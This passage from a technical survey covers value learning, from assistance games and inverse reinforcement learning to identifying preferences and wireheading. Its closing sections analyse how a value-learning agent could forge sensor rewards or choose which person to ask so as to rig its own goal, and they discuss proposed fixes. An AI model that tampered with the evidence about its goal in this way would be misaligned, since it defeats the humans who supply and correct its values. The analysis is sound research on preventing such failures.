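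They then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with an expert human. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the AI that imitated an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

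These results show that an agent can act usefully while still unsure of the goal, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. But the setting leaves out much of the difficulty. The assistant already knows how blocks behave, so the only dynamics it has to learn are what the person will do. Each game has one person with one fixed goal. The network also learns to predict goals by training on the correct plan of every house, which the simulator supplies, whereas no one could supply correct answers about what people want in general.

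Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version for language models in which the actions are messages and the hidden goals are written task descriptions. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions before starting and to fix bugs that the person had not noticed.

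### Which parts exist

Researchers have built several parts of Dearnaley's proposal separately.

| Part of the proposal | Closest working version | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted set of theories about the world | MC-AIXI-CTW | Theories about anything beyond recent percepts |
| Dynamics and utilities learned from the same data | Herman and colleagues | Weights for rival pairs of theories |
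| Utilities inferred from a world model | *Finding Goals in the World Model* | Anything larger than a very small example |
| Acting while the goal is uncertain | Laidlaw and colleagues | Unknown dynamics, and goals that no one can label |

None of these systems combines the utilities of several people, decides whether to test the world or ask a person, or allows for errors in its theories about both the world and utilities at once. Joining the existing parts would also be difficult. AssistanceZero learned to infer goals in a simulator that already contained the rules of the world and a model of the person, while Dearnaley's agent would have to build and revise its own simulator from experience.

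## Can data reveal what someone values?

A value learner has to infer a person's values from evidence, but different values can lead to the same behaviour. Some of these ambiguities are harmless and some disappear with better experiments, though one remains however much the learner observes.

### Ambiguities that better experiments remove

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward function assigns one number to each state. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which behaviour is best. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states therefore acts just like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two functions differ only in scale and zero point, which matters only to an assistant that has to weigh one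 person's wishes against another's. An observer also can't rule out that the agent values all states equally, since any behaviour would then be optimal.

Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen the agent in only one environment. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square $y$ along the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, then it values $y$, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

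An experimenter who could create any dynamics at all would need very few experiments. They would first let the agent choose between pairs of states. A single experiment can compare many pairs at once, so each one halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For every other state $s$, the agent then chooses between staying in $s$ and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the best. At the value of $\alpha$ where the agent is indifferent,

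$$R(s)=\alpha R_{\min}+(1-\alpha)R_{\max}.$$

The experimenter finds this value by repeatedly halving the range for all states in parallel. The number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 27 experiments are enough.

Amin and Singh also tested the more realistic case of an experimenter who can only build walls. In mazes of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. The experimenter did better by using several mazes and choosing each new one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the original work on assistance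 games considered only one environment and so left this kind of ambiguity unresolved.

All of this assumes that the agent is optimal. A person who walks past a good café may dislike it or may not have noticed it.

### Any values can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people are optimal. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees the policy $\pi$, and a pair is compatible with it if

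$$p(R)=\pi.$$

To separate this problem from a shortage of data, they assume that the observer already knows the dynamics and the person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every state. More observation would therefore add nothing.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ (a map from reward functions to policies) with $p(R)=\pi$. The proof takes $p$ to be the planner that outputs $\pi$ for every input. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that do not produce $\pi$ for any reward function.

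In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given the reward function is

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and no one can calculate it without a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be.

The ambiguity can be very costly for an assistant. Let $\sigma$ be the assistant's policy, and let its regret be the return it loses compared with the best policy for $R$:

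$$\text{Reg}(\sigma,R)=V^*_R-V^\sigma_R.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for every $\sigma$,

$$\max_R\text{Reg}(\sigma,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\sigma',R}\text{Reg}(\sigma',R).$$

Whatever policy $\sigma$ the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that fits the evidence, because if $R$ fits the evidence, so does $-R$. Let $W$ be the worst possible regret, and suppose that a policy $\sigma'$ has this regret under $R$. Then either $\sigma$ falls at least $W/2$ short of the best policy for $R$, or it beats $\sigma'$ by at least $W/2$ under $R$. In the second case, $\sigma$ loses to $\sigma'$ by the same amount under $-R$, so its regret under $-R$ is at least $W/2$.

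### Coffee in the evening

In a small example, a person chooses between two actions, drinking coffee and drinking water, in two states, morning and evening. The observer knows that the person drinks coffee in both states. Most people would guess that the morning coffee is a sensible choice and the evening coffee is a habit that ruins the person's sleep. The table compares this guess with four other pairs that produce the same behaviour.

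| Pair | Morning reward (coffee, water) | Evening reward (coffee, water) | How the planner chooses | What an assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable guess | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Best drink in the morning, coffee out of habit in the evening | Coffee, then water |
| Indifferent planner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Coffee whatever the rewards are | Anything |
| Greedy planner | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Highest immediate reward | Coffee both times |
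| Anti-greedy planner | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lowest immediate reward | Water both times |
| Reasonable guess, reversed | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Worst drink in the morning, coffee out of habit in the evening | Water, then coffee |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs with indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy planners "degenerate". Anyone can construct them for any policy. The greedy pair uses a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair uses $-R_\pi$. The pairs in the table support all four ways of serving the two drinks.

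Rewards can range from −1 to 1, so the assistant could lose at most 2 on each drink, or 4 in total. For any fixed plan, some reward function makes it lose all 4. If it tosses a coin for each drink, its expected loss is at most 2. This matches the bound exactly, so in this example knowing the person's behaviour completely is no better than tossing a coin.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

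Armstrong and Mindermann argue that giving more weight to simpler explanations, as AIXI does, would not remove this result, even though the degenerate pairs look contrived. Results of this kind, known as no free lunch theorems, usually no longer hold under a simplicity prior.

They measure a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(p,R)$. A short program can apply any planner to its reward function and output the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But turning the policy into a degenerate pair also takes only a short program, such as "ignore the reward and do this". The degenerate pairs are therefore within a constant $c$ of the simplest pair that fits:

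$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;\min_{p(R)=\pi}K(p,R)+c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and 0 is the reward function that is zero everywhere. The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Reversing a pair takes two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner's input, so $(p,R)$ and its reverse also have nearly the same complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must record exactly how and when the person is biased. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how large this effect is for them and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy also doesn't determine what counts as bias and what counts as preference. Americans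 and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people give different answers about their own values depending on the order of the questions.

Suppose the person's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair takes 10,020, and the reasonable pair takes 10,200. A prior of $2^{-K}$ then makes the degenerate pair $2^{180}$ times as probable as the reasonable one.

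These claims are less rigorous than the theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour. Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is written as the single digit 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like applying a planner or adding a minus sign, have short programs, but how short is a matter of judgement. Their arguments for the conjecture are qualitative. One is that centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple method for separating biases from values.

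Much of the argument holds even if the conjecture is false. The reasonable pair would then be as simple as the degenerate pairs instead of more complex, and it would still be roughly as simple as its own reverse. An agent that gave $R$ and $-R$ equal weight would calculate an average reward of zero for every action. If the weights were only nearly equal, its choices would depend on which of the two happened to be a few bits shorter.

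Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalties for running time and find that versions of the degenerate pairs run about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails too, because a degenerate pair can use the greedy planner, which is about as simple as a planner can be, or the zero reward function, which is the simplest possible.

### Adding assumptions about people

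People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that did not come from observation and simplicity alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what someone values.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already contains one. Its usual formula, with utility $u$ and reliability $\beta$, makes the probability of an option proportional to $e^{\beta u}$. Since

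$$e^{\beta u}=e^{(-\beta)(-u)},$$

a person who seeks $u$ and a person who reliably does the opposite of what $-u$ recommends would behave identically. Designers rule out the second description by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. No data supports this requirement, but hardly anyone would object to it.

In the coffee example, assuming that people tend to choose what is better for them rules out the anti-greedy pair and the reversed guess, but it doesn't establish whether the person likes coffee in the evening. That takes a further assumption, for instance that people's complaints the next morning are better evidence of their values than their habits are. Such assumptions are more open to dispute and can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an agent with a mistaken model of people may make disastrous decisions with high confidence. They see some promise in work that starts from a nearly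 rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

### Evidence from inside the head

The theorem also applies to speech, because speech is behaviour. If the person says "I shouldn't have had that coffee", their policy produced that sentence too, and every pair in the table can account for it. A person's mental processes might be more informative, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker.

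In a poker game, Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, matching Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want money and have calculated that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may love Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet they lead to the same action.

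An observer who could read Alice's algorithm could tell whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. The variables in a human brain have no labels, so the observer would have to work out what they mean. Watching Alice in other games would help in practice, but only because the observer already makes many assumptions about how people pursue money and love.

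### Agents and devices

The indifferent planner model treats a person as something that reacts without wanting anything. *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau, McGill and Legg, proposes a Bayesian test of whether a system is better described this way or as pursuing a goal. The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer can explain a system mechanically or by treating it as a rational agent. Physics predicts a stone's fall better than assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground, but saying that a Go program wants to win is a much shorter description than listing all its numerical settings.

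The test compares two mixtures. The device mixture $M_d$ averages over rules that turn inputs $x$ directly into outputs $y$. The agent mixture $M_g$ averages over goals and over how often the system takes an optimal action for its goal. If both start with a probability of one half, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}.$$

Orseau, McGill and Legg tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is directly in front of it. The table gives the log loss of each mixture, so lower numbers mean a better description.

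| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes its goal on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

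The triangle that changed its goal counts as an agent only because the agent mixture allowed for goal changes. Without that allowance, the mixture's log loss on this triangle would have been 92.1, and the device description would have scored better.

The test can reject the indifferent planner, and it works even when behaviour is far from perfect. But it succeeds because its list of goals is so short and leaves out the contrived goal of making exactly these moves. The test also doesn't solve the problem of reversed rewards. Orseau, McGill and Legg treat all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so when there are only two actions, their formula assigns the same probability to a system that always takes the best action as to one that never does.

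With a universal prior, the comparison would become less decisive, because one of the device programs would be an interpreter that can run any agent. Describing an agent as a device would then take at most a fixed number of extra bits. The speed prior may instead make everything look like an agent, because it penalises devices for every step of computation but does not penalise agents for planning. To compensate, Orseau, McGill and Legg suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. They describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge.

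### Scoring how well a goal explains a policy

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme that aims at a mathematical theory of agents, Kosoy argues that behaviour can reveal a utility function if the policy is good enough at pursuing it. The proposal gives every policy an agency score, which is roughly

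$$\text{agency}(\pi)=\max_U\bigl[\text{skill of }\pi\text{ at }U-K(U)\bigr],$$

with both terms in bits. The full definition also searches over the agent's possible priors and penalises complicated ones. The utility function that comes closest to the maximum is the best candidate for what the agent wants.

Suppose again that a person's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe. A 500-bit goal at which the person shows 3,000 bits of skill scores 2,500. The contrived goal of doing exactly what the person does fits perfectly, but it takes about 10,000 bits to write down, which cancels out the skill and leaves a score near zero. The reversed goal scores even lower, because the person is bad at achieving it.

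This solves the problem by assuming that agents are good at getting what they want. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for, so it doesn't contradict their theorem. Kosoy defends the assumption by pointing out that people who learn about an irrational habit tend to recognise it as a mistake and change it. This suggests that the habit comes from limited computation or noise rather than from their values. Kosoy also argues that asking whether an AI is safe or good already presupposes that people have values.

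The remaining difficulty is that the best candidate may not be unique. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy for two utility functions, they must be equivalent in a certain local sense. A reader doubted this, and Kosoy agreed in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. Any utility function can be changed so that everything is worth 0 after some action the agent never takes. The agent still has no reason to take that action, so its policy can stay the same. Kosoy has suggested ways to repair the conjecture but has not proved a corrected version.

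The counterexample matters when an assistant has abilities the person lacks. If the person never moves abroad, both functions explain the person's behaviour, but the assistant can learn how good life abroad would be from only one of them.

Kosoy also notes that the inference is presumably exact only for a perfect agent, which needs no help. For a less capable person, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out whatever an assistant gains by pursuing it more effectively. The assistant would then need some other advantage, such as faster computers.

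### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx's proposal for inferring values that people never reveal by acting comes with a formula. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i\bigl[V(x_i)-V(\neg x_i)\bigr]\bigl[P(x_i\mid o)-P(x_i\mid\neg o)\bigr],$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The probabilities are those the person believes.

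Suppose Miriam considers catching the flu 10 units worse than staying healthy, and believes a vaccine would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth $10\times0.06=0.6$ to her, even if she gets no pleasure from it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer from her vaccination that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then predict that she would still want the vaccine if she were already immune, while the formula gives it a value of zero because it wouldn't reduce her risk.

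This method could let an agent learn much more from a limited number of choices, and it would partly fill the gap that Kosoy's counterexample exposes. If an agent knew what Miriam valued about her present life, it could estimate what she would think of life abroad. But the method needs some correct values to start from. Reversing the sign of every intrinsic value also reverses every derived value, so a Miriam with reversed values would be just as consistent. The method also requires knowing the person's beliefs, which the agent has to infer from the same behaviour. If someone picks up a tin of anchovies, they may want anchovies, or they may want tuna and have misread the label.

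De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an agent should do about values that depend on false beliefs. Someone may value smoking only because they think it is harmless. The formula can predict both what they want now and what they would want if they knew the risks, but it can't determine which the agent should act on.

### Rewards that the agent cannot perceive

An agent with a definite utility function may still be unable to tell how well it is doing. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa, but may never see the result.

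Some goals are impossible to learn. Suppose an agent can press a red or a blue button at each step, and one of them pleases an invisible spirit that has no effect on anything else. Pleasing the spirit is worth 1, and the agent initially thinks each button is equally likely to be the right one. Nothing it observes will ever change those odds, so it expects to earn 0.5 per step forever, while an agent that knew the right button would earn 1.

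The agent could replace the hidden reward with its expected value, which is 0.5 for both buttons. This doesn't change the expected utility of any policy, but the regret now appears to be zero, because no policy can earn more than 0.5 per step. The agent would seem to have nothing left to learn, even though it knows nothing about the actual hidden rewards. Kosoy therefore analyses the hidden rewards directly.

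Kosoy's solution is to define states by their observable consequences. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every future observation for every possible course of action. If no experiment can distinguish two situations, they count as the same state, so they must have the same reward. The reward function must also be continuous, and the reward of a lottery between two states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by the lottery's probabilities.

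Kosoy proves that a reward function meets these conditions exactly when some experiment can estimate it without bias. Running the experiment may itself reduce the reward. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers to shape metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but opening it makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips. The agent therefore has to look occasionally to learn which lever movements work, then keep the shutter closed.

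To prove a bound on regret, Kosoy makes further assumptions:

- The agent can see which state it is in, although it doesn't know at first what the state means. A robot that sorts balls by weight may see that a ball is gold without knowing whether gold is heavier than silver.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and the true dynamics are among the agent's hypotheses.
- There are no traps, so the agent can recover from any experiment. This excludes its own destruction.
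- The experiment that estimates the reward takes a limited time on average.

The agent then learns from occasional experiments and its average loss can be bounded, although it never perceives its reward directly.

People's answers to questions could serve as the experiment, and Kosoy gives such queries, which take resources, as one reason to study the problem. But the result doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. A person who wants $R$ would respond to every question and test in the same way as a person who wants $-R$ and has a reversed planner. The two therefore correspond to the same instrumental state, so every permitted reward function assigns them the same reward. An agent that treats an answer as an unbiased estimate of value already assumes that people can report what they want.

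Kosoy later developed a framework in which agents care about which computations the universe runs, whether or not they observe them. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy said that such an agent could want a computation to run but could never want one not to run, so it could not prefer that a suffering mind did not exist. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now includes a note that this problem has a "seemingly satisfactory" solution.

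### Pointing to people in a learned model

An agent that knows how to interpret people still has to find them in its model of the world. This is part of the pointers problem, the problem of making a goal refer to the right things in a model the agent learned for itself. Hibbard's suggestion of identifying John Smith by name, address and photographs was an early attempt to solve it.

Dearnaley is puzzled that anyone has considered it a challenge to match an agent's concepts to human ones since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. A language model contains a detailed map of human concepts that anyone can query, and the agent has its own detailed map of the same world. Dearnaley argues that there will almost always be just one good way to fit such large and complex maps together, and that standard methods for matching networks will usually find it. Even the ancient Greek elements of earth, water,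 air and fire correspond fairly well to solids, liquids, gases and plasma. If a few alternatives remain, the agent can ask people questions to choose between them.

This is a strong argument for concepts like "human", which have many connections to other concepts in both maps. De Blanc's corridor, where one of five positions had no clear counterpart in the old model, was far too small to provide such connections. But large maps can also contain different concepts with nearly the same connections, such as "what this person wants", "what this person says they want" and "what this person would approve of". A match could be excellent overall and still pick the wrong one, and asking the person a question would often produce the same answer under all three.

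Kosoy raises a similar difficulty about the boundary of a person. An AI that receives signals from sensors on someone's muscles may learn to refer to either the muscles or the sensors. It is also unclear whether a person's actions are muscle movements or signals in the brain, and whether they include an inner monologue. Kosoy's plan does not rely on human concepts. The AI would search its hypotheses about the universe for computations with high agency scores, then identify its user as the agent with which it had the shortest and tightest causal loop when it started running. For example, the user might be in the same room, reading the AI's screen while a camera recorded their reactions. The plan is still informal and depends on inferring a utility function from a policy, which is an unsolved problem.

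Language models may be more useful as a source of the normative assumptions that behaviour alone does not provide. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and when they are making a mistake, so a model trained on it could supply many of these assumptions. In the coffee example, its output would probably be that the person should have water in the evening. Relying on such judgements is still an assumption, and they vary between cultures and with how a question is put, as Armstrong and Mindermann observed of people.

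### What would settle the question

No experiment can show that people want $R$ rather than $-R$, because both descriptions predict the same results. Choosing between them requires agreeing on an assumption, and the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want is easy to accept. How much more would have to be assumed before data could determine the rest is an open question.

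Proving a corrected version of Kosoy's conjecture could partly answer this question by showing which utility functions remain possible when an agent is very capable. Proving a version for agents of limited ability would show how quickly the ambiguity grows as people make more mistakes.

Experiments could also test how many assumptions are needed to infer goals from behaviour. Researchers could build artificial agents with known goals and biases, then give a second group only the agents' behaviour and a short list of assumptions. If the second group's methods recovered the goals, even when the agents had kinds of bias that the list did not mention, a few assumptions would probably be enough. If every new bias required a new assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture would look right.

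The best available test with real people is whether a method can predict which of their own choices they will reject after learning more. The person in the example could drink water in the evening for a month, then choose freely. To test Dearnaley's claim, researchers would need to find cases where what people want differs from what they say or approve of, then check which of these a matched concept corresponds to.

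## Would the agent tamper with the evidence about its goal?

A value learner forms its beliefs about its goal from percepts, and its actions affect which percepts it receives. Dewey's agent judges each future by what it would then believe about its goal, so it could gain by producing misleading evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted that very capable agents would tamper with evidence in this way, but the incentive exists even in a model small enough to solve by hand.

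### How a value learner can become a reward maximiser

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The action $a$ leads to a state $s$. A person sees this state and sends a reward equal to its utility under a utility function the agent doesn't know. The reward reaches the agent through a sensor, whose condition is part of the state. A working sensor passes the reward on unchanged, but the agent can alter the sensor, for example so that it always shows 1.

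The agent has two belief distributions and uses one of them, $B$, to predict what will happen. $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s$ after action $a$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of seeing reward $r$ in that state. If the sensor in state $s$ always shows 1, then $B(1\mid s)=1$.

The distribution $C$ is about the goal. It starts with a prior $C(u)$ over utility functions and takes every reward at face value, so a reward of $r$ in state $s$ rules out every function that gives $s$ a different utility:

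$$C(u\mid s,r)=\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r\mid s)},\qquad C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u).$$

The square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability of seeing $r$ if the sensor works.

The value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting state, judged by what the agent will believe after the reward:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s).$$

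After a reward of $r$, only functions with $u(s)=r$ have any weight left. The last sum is therefore an average of numbers that all equal $r$, and

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,r.$$

This is the expected reward, so the agent makes the same choices as one that maximises the reward signal, even though it learns a utility function and tries to maximise it.

Suppose that this agent plays chess and can choose between a neutral result and a loss. It considers two utility functions.

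| Utility function | Credence | Neutral result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$, losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$, losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to show 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible under $u_1$, so the agent becomes certain of $u_2$, under which the loss is worth 1. Playing honestly for the neutral result is worth 0 under both functions. The agent therefore forges the evidence, even though it initially thinks that losing is probably bad.

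The problem extends beyond rewards. Everitt and Hutter note that inverse reinforcement learning fits the same model if $r$ stands for a human action that the agent observes.

### Allowing only actions that keep the two distributions consistent

A designer could try to replace the face-value rule with one that gives less weight to forged rewards. But this would require describing every way in which the agent might alter its sensor. Everitt and Hutter instead compare the two distributions. When the sensor works, they should agree about which rewards to expect. An action is consistency-preserving if

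$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that might follow the action. The agent may choose only among these actions.

In the chess example, $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 after the forged loss, while $C$ assigns it probability 1/3. Because the distributions differ, the agent is not allowed to take this action. It is still allowed to lose honestly, because both distributions then assign probability 1/3 to a reward of 1 and 2/3 to a reward of −1.

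The restriction removes the incentive to forge evidence. For any consistency-preserving action, we can replace $B(r\mid s)$ with $C(r\mid s)$ and cancel:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u).$$

The last step holds because each function gives $s$ exactly one utility. Substituting this into the value of the action gives

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

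The reward no longer appears, and the agent judges each state by its current beliefs about the goal, so it can gain only by reaching better states. In the chess example, the neutral result is worth 0 and the honest loss is worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, so the agent avoids losing.

Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversing the sign of the reward, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent chose only consistency-preserving actions, which under most settings all led to states with a working sensor. These results confirm the algebra, but the agent could move directly to any state and knew what each one would do.

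### What the theorem leaves open

The designer has to supply a prior $C(u)$ that agrees with $B$ whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from a few states in which the sensor certainly works and solving for the prior that reproduces $B$'s predictions there. Two well-chosen states were enough for the toy problem, which had ten utility functions and seven reward levels. They leave open how to do this for an infinite class, such as all computable utility functions.

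The theorem removes a motive for tampering, but the agent could still alter its sensor by accident. In the neutral chess state, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. Everitt and Hutter say that it also passes after a loss, but this contradicts their definition, since $C$ assigns zero probability to a reward of 0 in that state. They expect such accidents to be rare because altering a sensor usually takes deliberate effort.

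The pool of utility functions can also cause trouble if it contains one that assigns high utility to a high sensor reading for its own sake, because that function fits every reward the agent could see, forged or not. Everitt and Hutter therefore want functions that depend little or not at all on the state of the sensor.

The test may also be too strict for an agent with broad beliefs. An agent like AIXI would give some probability to a broken sensor after any action, and then perhaps no action would pass. The designer could allow a small disagreement. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and

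$$\sum_r\bigl|B(r\mid s)-C(r\mid s)\bigr|\le\delta,$$

the formulas above imply that forging evidence can raise an action's value by at most $\delta$. In the chess example the disagreement is 4/3, which is exactly the difference between 1 and −1/3.

This bound covers a single step. Over many steps, each accepted reward changes $C$, and the next test uses the changed $C$. A series of small forgeries might each pass the test but together change the agent's goal a lot. Everitt and Hutter proved their theorem only for one action and one reward, and they name the extension to many steps as the natural next problem.

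### Conservation of expected ethics

The step in which the sum reduces to $C(u)$ expresses an older idea. Bayesian agents cannot expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction. If looking in the fridge will probably convince you that there is milk, you should already think that there probably is. Armstrong proposed in 2015 that beliefs about values should obey the same rule, and called it conservation of expected ethics:

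$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(u)\text{ after action }a\bigr]=P(u)\quad\text{for every }u\text{ and }a.$$

The agent can still learn, but no action may shift its expected beliefs about the goal.

Armstrong's example is an agent that gives equal probability to two values, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out that its programmers will say cake is right if it asks them, so asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, worth $0.5\times3=1.5$, so it doesn't ask. The agent violates the rule because it can predict the programmers' answer but hasn't yet updated its probabilities to match.

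The rule needs to be stronger than this. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever is easier, cake or death, or one of the harder, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without asking about its goal, it would make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. If it can ask, but knows the answer will be "the harder one is right", cake and death each keep an average probability of one half, so asking satisfies the rule. But the agent would then have to make one of the harder thing, for a value of 1, so it again prefers not to ask. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold conditional on every fact, such as "cake is easy". He doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this requirement, and says it might be too strict to be useful.

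His alternative is to compensate the agent whenever its utility function changes, so that it expects the same total utility whether the change happens or not. The agent then has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But it also has no reason to protect the equipment that delivers it, and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig or influence

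*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn and act over many steps. The paper's reward functions assign a value to a complete history, so they are utility functions in the sense used here. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability $P(u\mid h,\rho)$ of each utility function $u$ after a complete history $h$.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right utility function depends only on the environment $\nu$, and the history merely provides evidence about which environment is real:

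$$P(u\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\nu P(u\mid\nu)\,P(\nu\mid h).$$

A process is unriggable if every policy leads to the same average utility function. Let $h'$ be the history so far. Then

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h',\pi)\sum_u P(u\mid h,\rho)\,u$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker's utility function, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents might say.

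| Possible answers | Can the child rig the process? | Can the child influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree, the child only discovers a fact. If their answers are independent, the choice of which parent to ask can change the child's goal, but the child can't predict how. If the child knows that the parents disagree, choosing which parent to ask means choosing a goal.

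Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same average utility function after every history and therefore the same best behaviour. But the counterpart may involve strange goals. In the example of the independent parents, if both would say "banker", the goal can be one and a half times the banker's utility function minus half the doctor's.

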